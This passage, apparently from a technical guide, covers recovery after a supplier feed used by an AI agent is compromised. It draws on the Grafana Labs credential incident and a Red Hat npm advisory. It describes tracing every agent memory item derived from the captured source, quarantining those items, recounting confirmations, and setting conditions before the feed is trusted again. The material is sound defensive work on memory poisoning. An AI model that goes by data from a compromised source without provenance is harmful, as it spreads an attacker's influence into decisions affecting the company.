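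The TanStack malware ran on Grafana Labs' build machines on May 11, 2026, and the company replaced every credential it believed the attackers had taken. It missed one, and on May 14 an attacker used it to begin copying the company's entire collection of code repositories. Grafana Labs learned of this from a ransom demand and confirmed the intrusion on May 16. It then suspended all its GitHub applications within about three and a half hours, including those with no sign of compromise. Suspending everything and restoring access piece by piece is more disruptive than replacing selected credentials, but it doesn't require knowing everything the attacker stole.

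The next task is to find everything that came from the source after the capture. The company can start with the items the source supplied directly and repeatedly add whatever the agent derived from them:

D₀ = items the source supplied since the capture

Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ ∪ {items with at least one recorded input in Dₙ}

The search ends when a round adds nothing new. The company then quarantines those memory items and reviews every action that used one. It must also recount the confirmations for any value that the captured source helped confirm. If a value had exactly *k* confirmations and one came from the captured source, it no longer has enough.

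This search requires a log that names each stored item's particular source and the inputs used to produce it. TMA-NM records every stored item, confirmation and decision in a tamper-evident log, but its label "trusted tool" doesn't identify the tool. If the agent wrote notes without recording their inputs, the safest course is to quarantine every note from sessions in which the agent read the source.

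The starting date must also be chosen carefully, because the capture may have happened well before the alarm. For the supplier, the company could go back to the last payment that the supplier acknowledged receiving. Software companies search their builds in a similar way. *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that after the June attack on its npm packages, Red Hat traced its builds and dependencies and confirmed that none of its products contained a compromised version.

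### Restoring trust

Grafana Labs froze all non-critical code changes on May 18 and began lifting the freeze eight days later. Each repository first had to pass a full review and switch to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. The company could set similar conditions before it trusts the supplier's feed again:

- The supplier has found out how the thief got in and has closed that route.
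- The supplier has replaced its signing key and ended all open sessions, and the company has received the new public key through a channel the thief didn't control.
- The supplier has confirmed or withdrawn every record published since the capture.
- The company has rebuilt its baseline from evidence older than the capture.
- For the next few months, every high-stakes value from the feed needs independent confirmation, even if it hasn't changed.

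After a rug pull, these conditions are worthless, and the company has to replace the source.
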